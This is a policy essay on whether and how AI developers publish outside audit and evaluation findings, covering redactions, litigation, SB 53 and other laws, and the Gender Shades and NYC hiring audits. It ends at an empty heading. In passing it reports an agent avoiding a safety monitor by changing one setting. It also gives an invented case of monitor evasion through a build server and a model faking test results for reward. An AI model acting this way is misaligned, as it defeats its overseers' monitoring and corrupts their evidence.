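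Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue that the public knows about the July 2026 hacking incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic only because the companies disclosed them, and that no independent institution would have discovered them. Their claim may be too strong for the break-in at Hugging Face, which could have gone public itself. But an incident confined to a developer's own systems has no outside victim to report it.

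### Trade secrets

A competitor that reads an audit report might learn how a developer trained its model, how much computing power it used and which methods failed. The competitor would get for free what the developer paid to learn. Anthropic says it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because information about computing and training is commercially sensitive. Its remedy is to show the material to outside evaluators, who publish evidence and reasoned conclusions about the risks.

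This works for readers who trust the evaluator, but other researchers may still be unable to repeat the work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for frontier developers, acknowledges in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) that exact replication may be impossible when a test depends on a company's secrets or on infrastructure the company can't safely share. A reader who doubts the published result then has to take the evaluator's word for it or find a second evaluator with the same access.

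Evaluators also need to keep some test questions private, since a published test soon loses its value (Bucknall, Trager and Osborne, 2025, *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*). Information left out of a report may therefore protect the evaluator rather than the developer, so the report should state who asked for the omission.

### What Reuters reported in October 2026

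In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei said that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". Days later, OpenAI said that assessors should have "editorial independence". Both companies appeared to be giving up control over a report's conclusions and content.

On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. It cited two people familiar with the talks, who spoke anonymously because the talks were private. They said the companies feared that evaluators working in the companies' offices might take secrets to competitors. The parties were discussing whether company employees should watch the evaluators work, and whether to stop evaluators at one developer from working at another at the same time.

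Both companies wanted strict control until at least 5 October, but by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from that position (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. Evaluators it had worked with before chose their own methods, reached their own findings and decided what to publish. It kept a right to review and approve reports from new organisations while those organisations learned how its models worked. OpenAI said it did not want to approve whole reports. It usually removed confidential details, and evaluators could say publicly when it had made large cuts.

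Stan and Radar Digital give conflicting accounts of the contracts that Reuters saw. According to Stan, one contract stated that developers already using it let evaluators publish confidential details without the company's consent. Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026) describes contracts that forbid publishing such details without consent.

Anthropic's reply confirms an important part of the story, though anonymous sources can be mistaken or have an interest in the outcome. A right to approve a report is editorial control, even if it applies only to new evaluators. Anthropic reasonably wants to catch beginners' mistakes, but it could comment on drafts and publish a rebuttal if the evaluator disagreed. If it insists on approval, it could at least drop the requirement at a set point, such as the evaluator's second report. OpenAI's position sounds narrower,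 but whether it is depends on what OpenAI treats as confidential. In the August investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI could remove almost anything that was not already public.

The fear of leaks to competitors is also a poor reason to control the text of a report. An evaluator who wanted to pass on a training method would do it privately or in a new job, not in a document that the developer reads before publication. Supervision and cooling-off periods address that danger more directly, but employees may speak less freely when a colleague is listening. A ban on working at two developers would do little harm if it applied to individuals, but applying it to whole organisations would prevent METR from carrying out its current work at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

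Two days after the Reuters report, Anthropic announced that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic cannot veto publication, while EconoTimes reports that it can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. Both can be true, because a company may be able to remove parts of a report without being able to block it. How much METR has gained depends on whether Anthropic can remove whole findings or only the details behind them.

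Some of these cases will be difficult even for a company acting in good faith. Another person, who knew about the companies' past dealings with evaluators, told Reuters that what developers regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with the evidence needed to judge a model's risk. For example, how a developer rewards a model during training may be one of its most valuable secrets. If the method accidentally rewards deception, it is also the best explanation of why the model deceives people. An evaluator who can't mention the method can report the deception but can't show readers whether the developer has fixed its cause.

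### Details that would help attackers

People can also use a precise description of a weak safeguard to defeat it. METR found that an AI agent could avoid one of Anthropic's monitoring systems by changing a single setting. This finding was useful to the public, but while the flaw remained, it was also useful to anyone who wanted to misuse an agent.

The usual remedy is a grace period. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, normally gives the software's maker 90 days before publishing the details of an unfixed flaw.

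Delaying publication works well for most weaknesses in monitoring or access controls, because describing a weakness is much less dangerous after the company has fixed it. Delay works less well when several developers have the same weakness. If one company fixes its monitoring in July and the evaluator publishes in September, a competitor with a similar design may still be exposed. The evaluator could warn other developers privately before publishing, if its contract allowed this.

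Some details, such as instructions for making a pathogen more infectious, stay dangerous permanently. Readers rarely need the instructions themselves, but they do need to know whether the model could provide them, how the evaluator tested this and whether the safeguards stopped the model from doing so. A company can reasonably ask for the instructions to stay secret forever, but that does not justify removing the test result.

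### Lawsuits and compelled disclosure

After an audit, a company can't easily claim that it didn't know about a problem. If a hiring-software company's auditor reports in July that women's selection rate is 70% of men's, and the company is still selling the same software in December, a rejected applicant's lawyer can use the report to prove that the company knew.

A company that keeps an audit report private may still have to hand it over in a lawsuit. In US lawsuits, each side can demand relevant documents from the other, with some exceptions. After a hacker stole data about roughly 100 million Americans from the bank Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers commissioned a report on the breach from the security company Mandiant. The bank argued that the report was confidential legal work because its lawyers had commissioned it. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank to give the report to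 the customers who were suing it, because the bank would have needed a similar report even without a lawsuit.

Such cases give companies a reason to run audits through their lawyers, circulate few copies and publish nothing, since publishing a protected document generally ends its protection. They also discourage companies from commissioning audits at all. Publication carries a further risk for the company because people who didn't know they had been harmed may learn from the findings that they may have a claim. For those people, this is one of the main benefits of publication.

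Charnock and colleagues suggest that developers and evaluators agree in advance on how to publish findings, redact sensitive information and respond when a court demands documents. Their contract might require the evaluator to tell the developer promptly about any such demand, so that the developer can object before the evaluator hands anything over. This prevents surprises, but a damaging finding would still hurt the developer if it became public.

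The law could give companies more reason to publish audit findings. The US Environmental Protection Agency can waive much of the penalty for a company that discovers its own violation, reports it promptly and corrects it. A similar policy for AI could reduce fines for problems that a company published and fixed, while leaving victims free to seek compensation. A complete ban on using audit reports in court would probably lead to more reports, but it would also remove one of the few serious consequences a report can have. I think the narrower protection is better because it rewards the company for fixing the problem as well as for the audit.

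### Reputation and the share price

Publishing unfavorable audit findings can drive away a company's customers, staff and investors. The stakes are unusually high for frontier developers because, as Reuters notes, they are seeking trillion-dollar valuations in what could be major stock-market listings. A report that lowered a trillion-dollar company's value by 1% would cost its owners $10 billion. A company about to sell shares to the public also has a reason to delay publishing bad news until after the sale.

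In 2021, Facebook prepared a report on the most viewed material on its site, then held it back after executives worried about how it would look. The most viewed link was to a news article whose headline suggested that a coronavirus vaccine might have killed a doctor. Facebook released the report only after the *New York Times* revealed that it existed. This was the company's own report, not an audit, but executives could not have withheld it if an auditor had had the right to publish it.

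*Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, OReilly and colleagues, 2025) proposes countering this kind of secrecy by having the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US stock-market regulator, treat AI much as it has treated cybersecurity since 2023. Companies would report AI incidents on Form 8-K, which they already use to tell investors about major events between regular reports. Their annual reports would have a permanent section on AI strategy, governance, risks and dependence on other companies. The SEC would also explain which information about AI is "material", meaning important to a reasonable investor, and punish companies that exaggerate what they do with AI.

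These rules would make it riskier to hide a serious problem, because a company could face penalties for the silence as well as the problem. They would also help outsiders check some of what companies say about themselves. But they would require companies to make their own disclosures, not to publish an auditor's findings, and investors don't care about every harm the public cares about.

Suppose the hiring software accounts for 1% of a large company's sales. A ratio of 0.70 might mean that thousands of women miss out on a recommendation but make little difference to the company's profits, so it might not count as material. A failed break-in might not count either, even though it could be a valuable warning. The proposal would therefore mainly prompt companies to disclose failures that cost shareholders a lot of money, and companies would still need other reasons to publish the rest.

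### Other people's confidences

Audit reports can contain information that belongs to somebody other than the company. The hiring company's records include applicants' work histories and its customers' decisions about whom to employ. An auditor's notes may include the name of an engineer who criticised a manager.

Removing names from records does not always protect people's privacy. In 2006 Netflix published film ratings from nearly 500,000 subscribers with the names removed, and researchers later identified some of the subscribers by comparing the ratings with public reviews on another website. A company that hesitates to publish supposedly anonymous records may therefore be acting responsibly.

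An auditor can usually avoid identifying people by publishing totals instead of individual records, and by combining groups so small that their results could identify someone. If only one applicant for a job was over 60, for example, a table of results by age would reveal that person's score. The company can also ask customers in the sales contract to let an auditor publish results based on their records. These steps solve most of the privacy problem because the findings are about the software and the company, and readers don't need to know who the applicants were.

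Employees are harder to protect. If only one engineer maintains the monitoring system, colleagues will know who told the auditor that it was off for two weeks, even if the report mentions only "a member of staff". The auditor could confirm the fact from the system's logs and cite those instead. If there are no logs, the engineer should have a say in whether the statement appears. If the engineer wants it published and the company removes it "to protect staff", the company is mainly protecting itself.

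### Staff time

Outside assessments take engineers' time away from other work. Radar Digital reports that METR and Redwood Research visited OpenAI three times during their six-day investigation and had access to more than 1,000 logs of agents' activity. OpenAI's staff then had to read the draft, decide what to remove and comment on the rest.

The Frontier Model Forum warns that repeating all of a developer's tests takes a lot of time and computing power. Even a careful repetition will produce slightly different numbers because a model's answers vary, and someone then has to explain the differences. The forum says assessors more often reproduce only selected results, such as surprising ones, those critical to safety or those close to a threshold. Charnock and colleagues suggest using standard contracts, so that lawyers don't have to start from scratch each time, and assigning a company employee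 to coordinate the assessment.

These measures make assessments cheaper, but cost is a weak reason to withhold a finished one, because the company has already done most of the work. If five specialists each spend two days checking the draft for secrets, that takes ten working days, which a company with thousands of employees can easily spare. The same check is a burden for a hiring-software company with 20 employees, so a short report with a few counts and a ratio would be more reasonable there than a long one.

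### Telling a necessary redaction from a convenient one

A company can give any of these reasons honestly or as an excuse to remove a finding it dislikes, and a note reading "removed for confidentiality" would look the same in both cases. A legitimate redaction prevents a specific harm, would be just as necessary if the finding were favourable, and removes no more than it has to. Embarrassment does not count as such a harm, nor does losing customers who would leave if they knew the truth.

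The table applies this test to three invented passages from a draft report on a frontier developer.

| Passage in the draft | The company's reason for removing it | Would the company also remove good news of this kind? | What the public should be able to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Agents can avoid the monitor by sending commands through the build server." | Someone could use the route | Probably. A list of routes that the monitor does cover would also help an attacker. | "Agents can avoid the monitor by a simple route." The details follow after the repair, or after 60 days at the latest. |
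| "In 40% of training tasks, the model earned rewards for passing software tests. It faked the results in 6% of those tasks." | Competitors could copy the mix of training tasks | It would remove the 40%, but it would gladly publish a rate of 0% in place of the 6%. | "In many training tasks, the model earned rewards for passing software tests. It faked the results in 6% of those tasks." |
| "The head of safety asked for a two-week delay. The chief executive refused because of the stock-market listing." | Internal discussions are commercially sensitive | No. It would be happy for people to know that the chief executive had agreed. | The whole passage |

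The passage about the build server contains a real secret, but only for a limited time. The description of training mixes a trade secret with evidence of risk. The auditor can separate the two, but readers lose some information. If training involved a million tasks, a reader who knew that figure could calculate from the original wording that the model faked 24,000 results. The edited wording gives only the rate. The auditor could restore some of what was lost by adding "more than 10,000 cases", which would reveal little about the mix of tasks.

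The exchange about the delay would not help a competitor build a model or an attacker misuse one. The company might have a better argument for removing a few words, such as an unannounced listing date or advice from its lawyers, but that would not justify removing the refusal.

It is hard to know whether a company would have withheld the same information if it were favorable, but its past conduct often helps to show this. If it boasted about the size of a training run when it launched a model, it can't convincingly call the size a secret when an auditor connects it with a fault. The auditor can also check whether the company mostly asks to remove critical passages. Suppose half of a report is critical of the company, and 18 of the 20 passages it wants to remove are in that half. If its requests had nothing to do with whether a passage was critical, at least 18 would be in the critical half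 in only about one in 5,000 reports. This doesn't prove bad faith, because critical passages may contain more details about weaknesses, but it is a good reason for the auditor to question each request.

The test is of little use if the company applies it to itself. The auditor should judge first, and someone independent of both should settle disputes. The auditor could also publish how many cuts the company requested and the reason for each, which would make excuses easier to recognise without revealing what the company removed.

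### When competitors stay silent

A company may be willing to publish its audit findings but fear losing business to competitors that publish nothing. Suppose two companies each have 50 customers, and audits have found problems at both. If neither publishes, nothing changes. If only one publishes, 10 of its customers move to the other company, whose software may be worse. If both publish, customers have no reason to switch, and each company gains five new ones because buyers trust the industry more.

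| | Competitor publishes | Competitor stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Company publishes** | 55 customers | 40 customers |
| **Company stays silent** | 60 customers | 50 customers |

Whatever the competitor does, the company has more customers if it stays silent. The competitor is in the same position, so both stay silent and have 50 customers each, although each would have 55 if both published. Goodwill alone is unlikely to solve this, because a company that trusts its competitor to publish does best by breaking its own promise to publish.

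Customers often don't know which companies have had an audit, so they can't assume the worst about those that stay silent, as the theory of unravelling predicts they would. If they could, silent companies would not gain customers. The safety index partly makes up for this by naming the companies that did not answer. DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI stayed silent and got failing grades, so silence did not protect their reputations with the reviewers. But an index changes a company's behaviour only if customers, staff or governments care about the grade.

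Large buyers could have more influence. In the example, a company that would lose more than 10 customers by staying silent would do better to publish, whatever its competitor did. A government or a large employer could have that effect by refusing to buy hiring software without a published audit. This works for products with a few big customers, but is less likely to work for a chatbot with hundreds of millions of users or a model that a developer uses only internally.

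A rule that covers every major competitor deals most directly with the competitive disadvantage of disclosure. Strauss and colleagues want to reverse 2012 US rule changes that let large private companies avoid the public reporting required of listed companies. Otherwise, a developer could escape the SEC's disclosure rules by staying private, and its listed competitors could fairly complain. Companies based abroad could raise the same problem unless the rule covered everyone who sold AI systems in the United States.

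## What does the law require companies to have audited and to publish?

Five laws in the United States and the European Union set the main rules on what AI companies must disclose about safety. Only two require a company to hire an independent auditor and publish the report. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) has required this of the largest online platforms since 2023, and an Illinois law will require it of large frontier developers from 2028.

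| Law | What the company must keep | Who checks | What the public gets | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (since January 2026) | Anything it redacts from a published document, for five years | No auditor | A safety framework and a report on each new model | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same | No auditor | The same | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
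| Illinois's SB 315 (from January 2027, with frameworks and audits from January 2028) | The same, plus the full audit report until five years after the model is withdrawn | An auditor the company hires every year | The same, plus a summary and a redacted copy of the audit report | As in New York |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models (duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026) | Technical documentation, for ten years under the code of practice | Under the code, outside evaluators who test the models | A summary of the training data and, under the code, summaries of safety documents where needed | 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
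| EU AI Act, for high-risk uses such as hiring (from December 2027) | Automatic logs, for at least six months | Usually the company itself | An entry in a public database | The same |
| Digital Services Act (since 2023) | Documents behind its risk assessments, for three years | An auditor the platform hires every year | The risk assessment, the audit report and the platform's response | 6% of worldwide annual revenue |

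For a company with revenue of $10 billion a year, the largest fine for a first violation would be $1 million in any of the three states, about $300 million under the AI Act and $600 million under the DSA.

The state laws contain few rules on record-keeping. They require companies to keep what they redact, but not to record who approved a release or which objections they overruled. An Illinois auditor will have a right to see the relevant records, but only those the company chose to make.

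### The three state laws

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that California, New York and Illinois use nearly the same template. Most duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. The laws address "catastrophic risk", meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. They therefore don't cover the company that sells biased hiring software, although New York City separately requires employers to have hiring software audited for bias and to publish a summary.

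California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, the main part of SB 53, requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It lists ten topics for the framework, including the use of third parties to assess risks. When the developer releases a new model, it must also summarise its risk assessments, their results and how far outside evaluators took part, though it could meet this last requirement by reporting that none did.

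California and New York considered compulsory audits and dropped them. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required annual audits from 2030, which would have given the new AI auditing industry time to grow, according to the California Assembly's analysis. Late changes to the bill also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to a later analysis from the California Legislature. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports that New York's final RAISE Act left out the audits and lowered the fines that earlier drafts had proposed.

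Some information goes only to the state. Developers must send officials a confidential summary, normally every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* also exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public-records requests. The public will instead get a yearly report with anonymised totals, beginning in 2028.

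The definition of a critical safety incident is also narrow. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face caused no known injuries, so it would probably qualify under New York's law only if a model had deceived its developer to get around controls, the deception had happened outside a test designed to provoke it, and it had materially increased catastrophic risk. Lawyers could dispute whether the incident met any of these conditions.

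### What the public will see of an Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) gives a developer 30 days after receiving the audit report to publish a "high-level summary of the audit findings" and a redacted copy of the report on its website. The bill passed the Senate 52 to 5 and the House 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

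The auditor's report must state whether the developer "substantially complied" with its duties on frameworks and transparency. It must describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, assess the company's internal controls, and explain the audit's methods and what kind of information the auditor reviewed. It must also list the staff involved and their conflicts of interest. A reader should therefore be able to learn how a developer broke its framework and roughly how the auditor found out.

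The developer may redact whatever is necessary to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. It must describe the character of each redaction and justify it, as far as it can without revealing the secret. The act doesn't permit redactions to avoid embarrassment, so its limits are tighter than those OpenAI set for the August 2026 investigation of the break-in. But the developer chooses what to redact, and the act gives the auditor no right to publish an objection.

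The public can't get the missing information through a records request, because the act exempts the auditor's working papers and any unredacted report that the state holds. State officials may not be able to get it either. The act gives the attorney general and the state's emergency agency access to the report "with redactions", whereas tiered reporting is usually meant to give the regulator the fullest version. The attorney general might still obtain the unredacted report in a lawsuit.

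The audit is a compliance review, and the auditor does not judge whether the framework is good enough. The audit also does not cover the developer's duty to report incidents, which is in a different section of the act. The auditor must follow "generally accepted auditing standards", but nobody has yet settled such standards for frontier AI.

The act's rules on auditor independence resemble the ordinary audit system in Gujarat more than the reformed one. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. But the developer chooses and pays the auditor, so an auditor can still lose next year's contract by being strict. The act doesn't require rotation of auditors, a second auditor to repeat a sample of the work, or a cooling-off period for staff who move between the developer and the auditor.

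A developer that skips the audit faces a fine of up to $1 million. Failing to follow the framework is an offence, though failing the audit is not, so the attorney general could use a critical report as evidence for a case.

### The European rules

The AI Act treats hiring software as high-risk. The software's maker will have to build in automatic logging, and both the maker and the employers who use the software will have to keep any logs they control for at least six months. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but EU negotiators agreed in May to postpone them to 2 December 2027. The maker will assess for itself whether the software meets the requirements. Outside assessors, called notified bodies, are involved mainly with certain biometric systems.

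For the most capable general-purpose models, the act requires developers to evaluate and reduce severe risks, and the code of practice gives them a way to show they have done so. Signing the code is voluntary, but a developer that refuses, as Meta did, must still meet the act's requirements in some other way. The code commits signatories to having "adequately qualified independent external evaluators" test their models, as Charnock and colleagues note. It makes exceptions for a model that is about as safe as one already assessed, and for a developer that searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

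These evaluators test models and do not audit the company. Their results go into a report for the Commission's AI Office, and the developer publishes a summary only when necessary to assess or reduce the risks. European officials may therefore learn much more than the public.

The DSA requires the most publication, but it covers AI, such as the software that recommends posts, only within services that have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each platform must have an annual audit of whether it meets its duties under the act and any codes of conduct it has joined. The auditor's opinion is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the opinion is anything other than "positive", the platform has a month to explain what it will change or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response within three months of receiving the report. It may remove confidential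 material from the public version, but it must send regulators the complete version and its reasons for the removals, which Illinois does not require.

DSA auditors can't sell the platform other services related to the audit in the 12 months before or after it. They also can't audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, but the platform still chooses and pays them.

The DSA also gives outsiders a way to check the auditors. Since October 2025, researchers without commercial interests have been able to apply to a national regulator for a platform's internal data to study risks such as the spread of illegal content. If the regulator approves, the platform must provide the data or propose another way to answer the researchers' question. None of the three state laws gives researchers a comparable right.

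### How a promise becomes enforceable

SB 53 lets developers write most of their own rules and then holds them to what they wrote. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains that legislators who set detailed rules now might entrench bad ones because AI changes so fast, but that waiting for better evidence could expose people to serious harm. The law therefore relies on companies' expertise, makes them disclose their evidence, and gives public bodies some power to verify it.

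The developer in the earlier example ignored 300 alarms that it had promised to review within a day. Before SB 53, it would have broken its promise and perhaps received bad publicity. If the promise is in the framework it publishes under SB 53, ignoring the alarms violates the law, and the attorney general can sue. If the developer also announces that it reviewed every alarm, it commits a second violation, unless it made the statement in good faith and on reasonable grounds.

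The developer can still avoid liability by changing the commitments in its framework. It has 30 days after a material change to publish the new framework and a justification. It can also word the commitments so vaguely that nobody can prove a violation.

The fine alone is a weak deterrent. A company with revenue of $5.2 billion a year takes in $100 million a week, so a $1 million fine costs it less than two hours of sales. If keeping a promise would delay a profitable model by a week, breaking it and paying the fine would be much cheaper. A court's finding that the company had lied about safety could do more damage than the fine.

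Companies can also be sued under other laws. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general sued OpenAI, accusing it of deceptive safety claims and calling it a "public nuisance" (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). The attorney general began investigating after the Hugging Face break-in and now says that OpenAI's poor security made the break-in "entirely foreseeable" (Huo, *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, 2026).

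### The Midas Project's allegation

*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI in September 2026 of breaking SB 53 at least three times that year. In May, OpenAI had published its Frontier Governance Framework, under which it would place models in risk tiers from one to three. The framework covers four categories of risk: cyberattacks, biological, chemical and other weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of control over a model. OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, without publishing a tier for any of them.

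OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied and that it shares its findings through system cards and safety frameworks. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. It said the newer document explains how its practices align with regulations. The Midas Project objects that the Preparedness Framework has no category for loss of control, the danger that the Hugging Face break-in had just made prominent.

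OpenAI's newer document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, states that it "is our Frontier AI Framework" for the purposes of California's law, so OpenAI must follow it and can't easily treat it as mere explanation. But it doesn't expressly promise to publish a tier for every model. It says OpenAI uses tiers "where appropriate and practicable", describes most of the loss-of-control tiers as exploratory, and sets out no tiers for manipulation.

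The Midas Project's case is stronger if it relies on the statute. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish summaries of the catastrophic-risk assessments it conducts under its framework, and the results of those assessments. According to its framework, OpenAI currently estimates the severity and probability of harm from loss of control. If it did this for Astra, it should have published a summary, and if it didn't, it may have departed from its framework. OpenAI could still argue that the test results in the system card amount to a summary, even though the card has no section on loss of control.

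Outsiders can't tell which of these things happened, but an auditor with access to OpenAI's internal assessments could. Under the Illinois rules, the auditor would also have to report any material deviation and the company's reasons for it. California doesn't require such an auditor, and only its attorney general can seek the fine.

The Midas Project had made a similar accusation in February about GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI answered that its framework required extra safeguards only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It also admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" (Fortune, 2026). An ambiguous promise deserves less credit than a clear one, because a company that writes its own rules can benefit from the ambiguity.

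### The White House accord

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI cites for its embedded assessments, is voluntary. As summarized publicly by Anthropic, its pledge to partner with outside auditors or evaluators doesn't specify a level of access, require publication or set a penalty, so a company might satisfy it by hiring one evaluator for one week.

The accord fits the federal government's general approach. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, an executive order of 2 June 2026 reflects the Trump administration's preference for voluntary engagement with companies. The firm thinks Illinois's audit requirement may make its law more vulnerable to a federal challenge than California's or New York's.

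State law could still give the accord some legal force. If a developer copied its pledge into the framework it publishes in California, it would have to keep the pledge. If it falsely claimed that independent evaluators had checked its management of catastrophic risks, it could be liable for a misleading statement even if its framework didn't include the pledge.

### Does a legal duty destroy the signal?

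If the law requires every company to do something, doing it reveals nothing about a company's sincerity. Whether the public loses information as a result depends on what the law requires companies to publish.

Suppose the law makes all 1,000 companies in the earlier example publish the result of one audit. Readers can no longer infer anything from a company's willingness to publish, but they get better evidence from the results, which distinguish the 600 companies with clean reports from the other 400. Without the law, many of those 400 could have hidden a bad result by not publishing it.

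An unsafe company can write a safety framework, like a statement of principles, as easily as a safe one can. A law that requires companies to publish their frameworks is therefore informative only when somebody checks the documents against what the companies do.

Once the law sets a minimum, companies can signal accountability by exceeding it. A developer could commission an Illinois-style audit in 2027, a year early, and promise in advance to publish the result. It could also let someone else choose the auditor, or give state officials the unredacted report. Each of these steps is riskier for a developer with something to hide. The embedded assessments that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised also go beyond what any of the three states requires.

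The law also makes some existing signals stronger. Missing a precise deadline in a safety framework used to expose a company only to criticism, but now it can lead to a lawsuit, so setting one is better evidence that the company intends to meet it. The same risk gives cautious lawyers a reason to replace deadlines with phrases like "where appropriate". Regulators could limit this by requiring a minimum level of detail. New York's law, unlike California's, already requires developers to describe their practices "in detail", and the state's Department of Financial Services has broad power to make further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

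Companies can also signal accountability by supporting stricter laws. OpenAI opposed SB 53 before it passed. In August 2026, after the break-in, it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, 2026). The request may have been a sincere response to new evidence, and it may also have suited OpenAI commercially. Darren Kimura, head of the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that a large company can absorb the cost of new safeguards more easily than its smaller competitors.

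The specific rules a company supports are therefore more informative than its general enthusiasm for regulation. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a bill that required independent tests for catastrophic risks every six months, with public reports and penalties. Weeks later, OpenAI endorsed a version without those requirements, according to Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models*. Public reports would most damage a developer whose models did badly, so supporting them is a better signal than supporting rules that are merely expensive. But an endorsement commits a company to little if the bill never passes, and Anthropic could send a stronger signal by publishing such reports every six months without waiting for a law.

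## Does publishing audit findings change what companies do?

Publishing an audit's findings could have three effects. The company may fix the faults the auditor found. Companies may behave better in advance because they expect someone to audit them and publish the findings (deterrence). Readers may come to trust the company more or less. The evidence is strongest for repairs, but the clearest case involves only a few companies and a fault that outsiders could easily measure.

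### Gender Shades

In May 2017 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested software from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii that guessed whether a face was a man's or a woman's. They used photographs of members of parliament, roughly balanced by gender and skin tone. All three products made the most mistakes on darker-skinned women. In December they sent the companies a version of their paper that didn't name them, and in February 2018 they published it with the names as *Gender Shades*.

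In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) repeated the test in August 2018 and added products from Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the difference between each product's highest and lowest error rates across the groups.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Gap in May 2017 | Gap in August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Megvii | Yes | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
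| IBM | Yes | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5 points |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4 points |

All three named companies released new versions, IBM after 66 days and the other two after about six months. The new versions' error rates for darker-skinned women were between 18 and 30 percentage points lower. The products also became more accurate overall, so the companies did not have to make them less accurate for other people.

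The comparison with Amazon and Kairos is limited because nobody had measured their products in 2017, so they may have started even further behind and improved just as much. The sample is only five companies, and the researchers did not choose the named ones at random. The named companies may also have been planning updates already, although IBM and Microsoft both mentioned Gender Shades when they released theirs.

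Success on this test doesn't guarantee success elsewhere. The researchers had not released their photographs, but a company could have used their description to assemble a similar set and tune its software to it. Results also depend on which guesses the tester counts. On its own version of the test, IBM counted only guesses with a confidence score above 99% and reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women, while Raji and Buolamwini found 17%.

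IBM's response to the audit also caused a new problem. The company built a more diverse collection of faces from photographs on Flickr, without giving the people in them a chance to refuse. An auditor who rechecked only the error rates would have recorded an improvement and missed this problem.

Gender Shades had advantages that most audits of AI companies lack. Anyone who paid for the software could test it, a second team could repeat the test, and naming three competitors gave each a reason not to be the last to improve. The companies had not commissioned the audit and could not edit or block it. It is therefore good evidence that outsiders can prompt companies to fix their products by publishing findings, but little evidence about audits that a company commissions and publishes itself.

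### Employers and New York's hiring law

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers that use automated hiring software to have it audited for bias every year and to publish a summary of the results. The law sets no minimum ratio between different groups' selection rates. Publication was meant to let applicants avoid employers with poor results, which would push employers towards fairer software.

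*Null Compliance* (2024) describes an early check on whether employers complied with the law. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched for information about 391 employers as a determined applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each. After verifying the results and writing to the employers, the researchers had audit reports from 18 employers and notices telling applicants about the software from 13. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit. There were few other published audits in the city. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) puts the number linked to the law at nineteen in its first six months.

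The figures don't show that about 95% of employers broke the law. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Employers judge for themselves whether they meet any of these conditions. Two employers could use the same software, and only the one that gave its scores more weight than any other factor would have to publish an audit.

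An employer without a report might therefore use no such tool, have decided that the law doesn't apply, or be hiding a bad result. The researchers call this "null compliance", because outsiders can count only the employers that comply. Of the 26 employers that answered their questions, 23 said that the law did not apply to them. A missing report is therefore weak evidence, as the theory of disclosure predicts.

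Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below the 0.80 threshold of the four-fifths rule, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many hiring tools, perhaps most, fall below it. Several of these auditors had clients that paid for an audit of a tool the law covered and then declined to post the results. One employer took down a report that showed ratios below 0.80 in two areas, though it may have done so because it had stopped using the tool.

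Selective posting could produce results like these even if the software were often biased. Suppose 100 employers have their software audited and half fail. If all 50 that pass publish their reports, but only 2 that fail do, 96% of the published reports will be favourable.

An employer with a bad report has a financial reason to withhold it. The city can charge up to $1,500 per violation per day, or about $550,000 a year for one continuing violation. A discrimination lawsuit based on the published ratios could cost far more.

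### Did employers fix their software?

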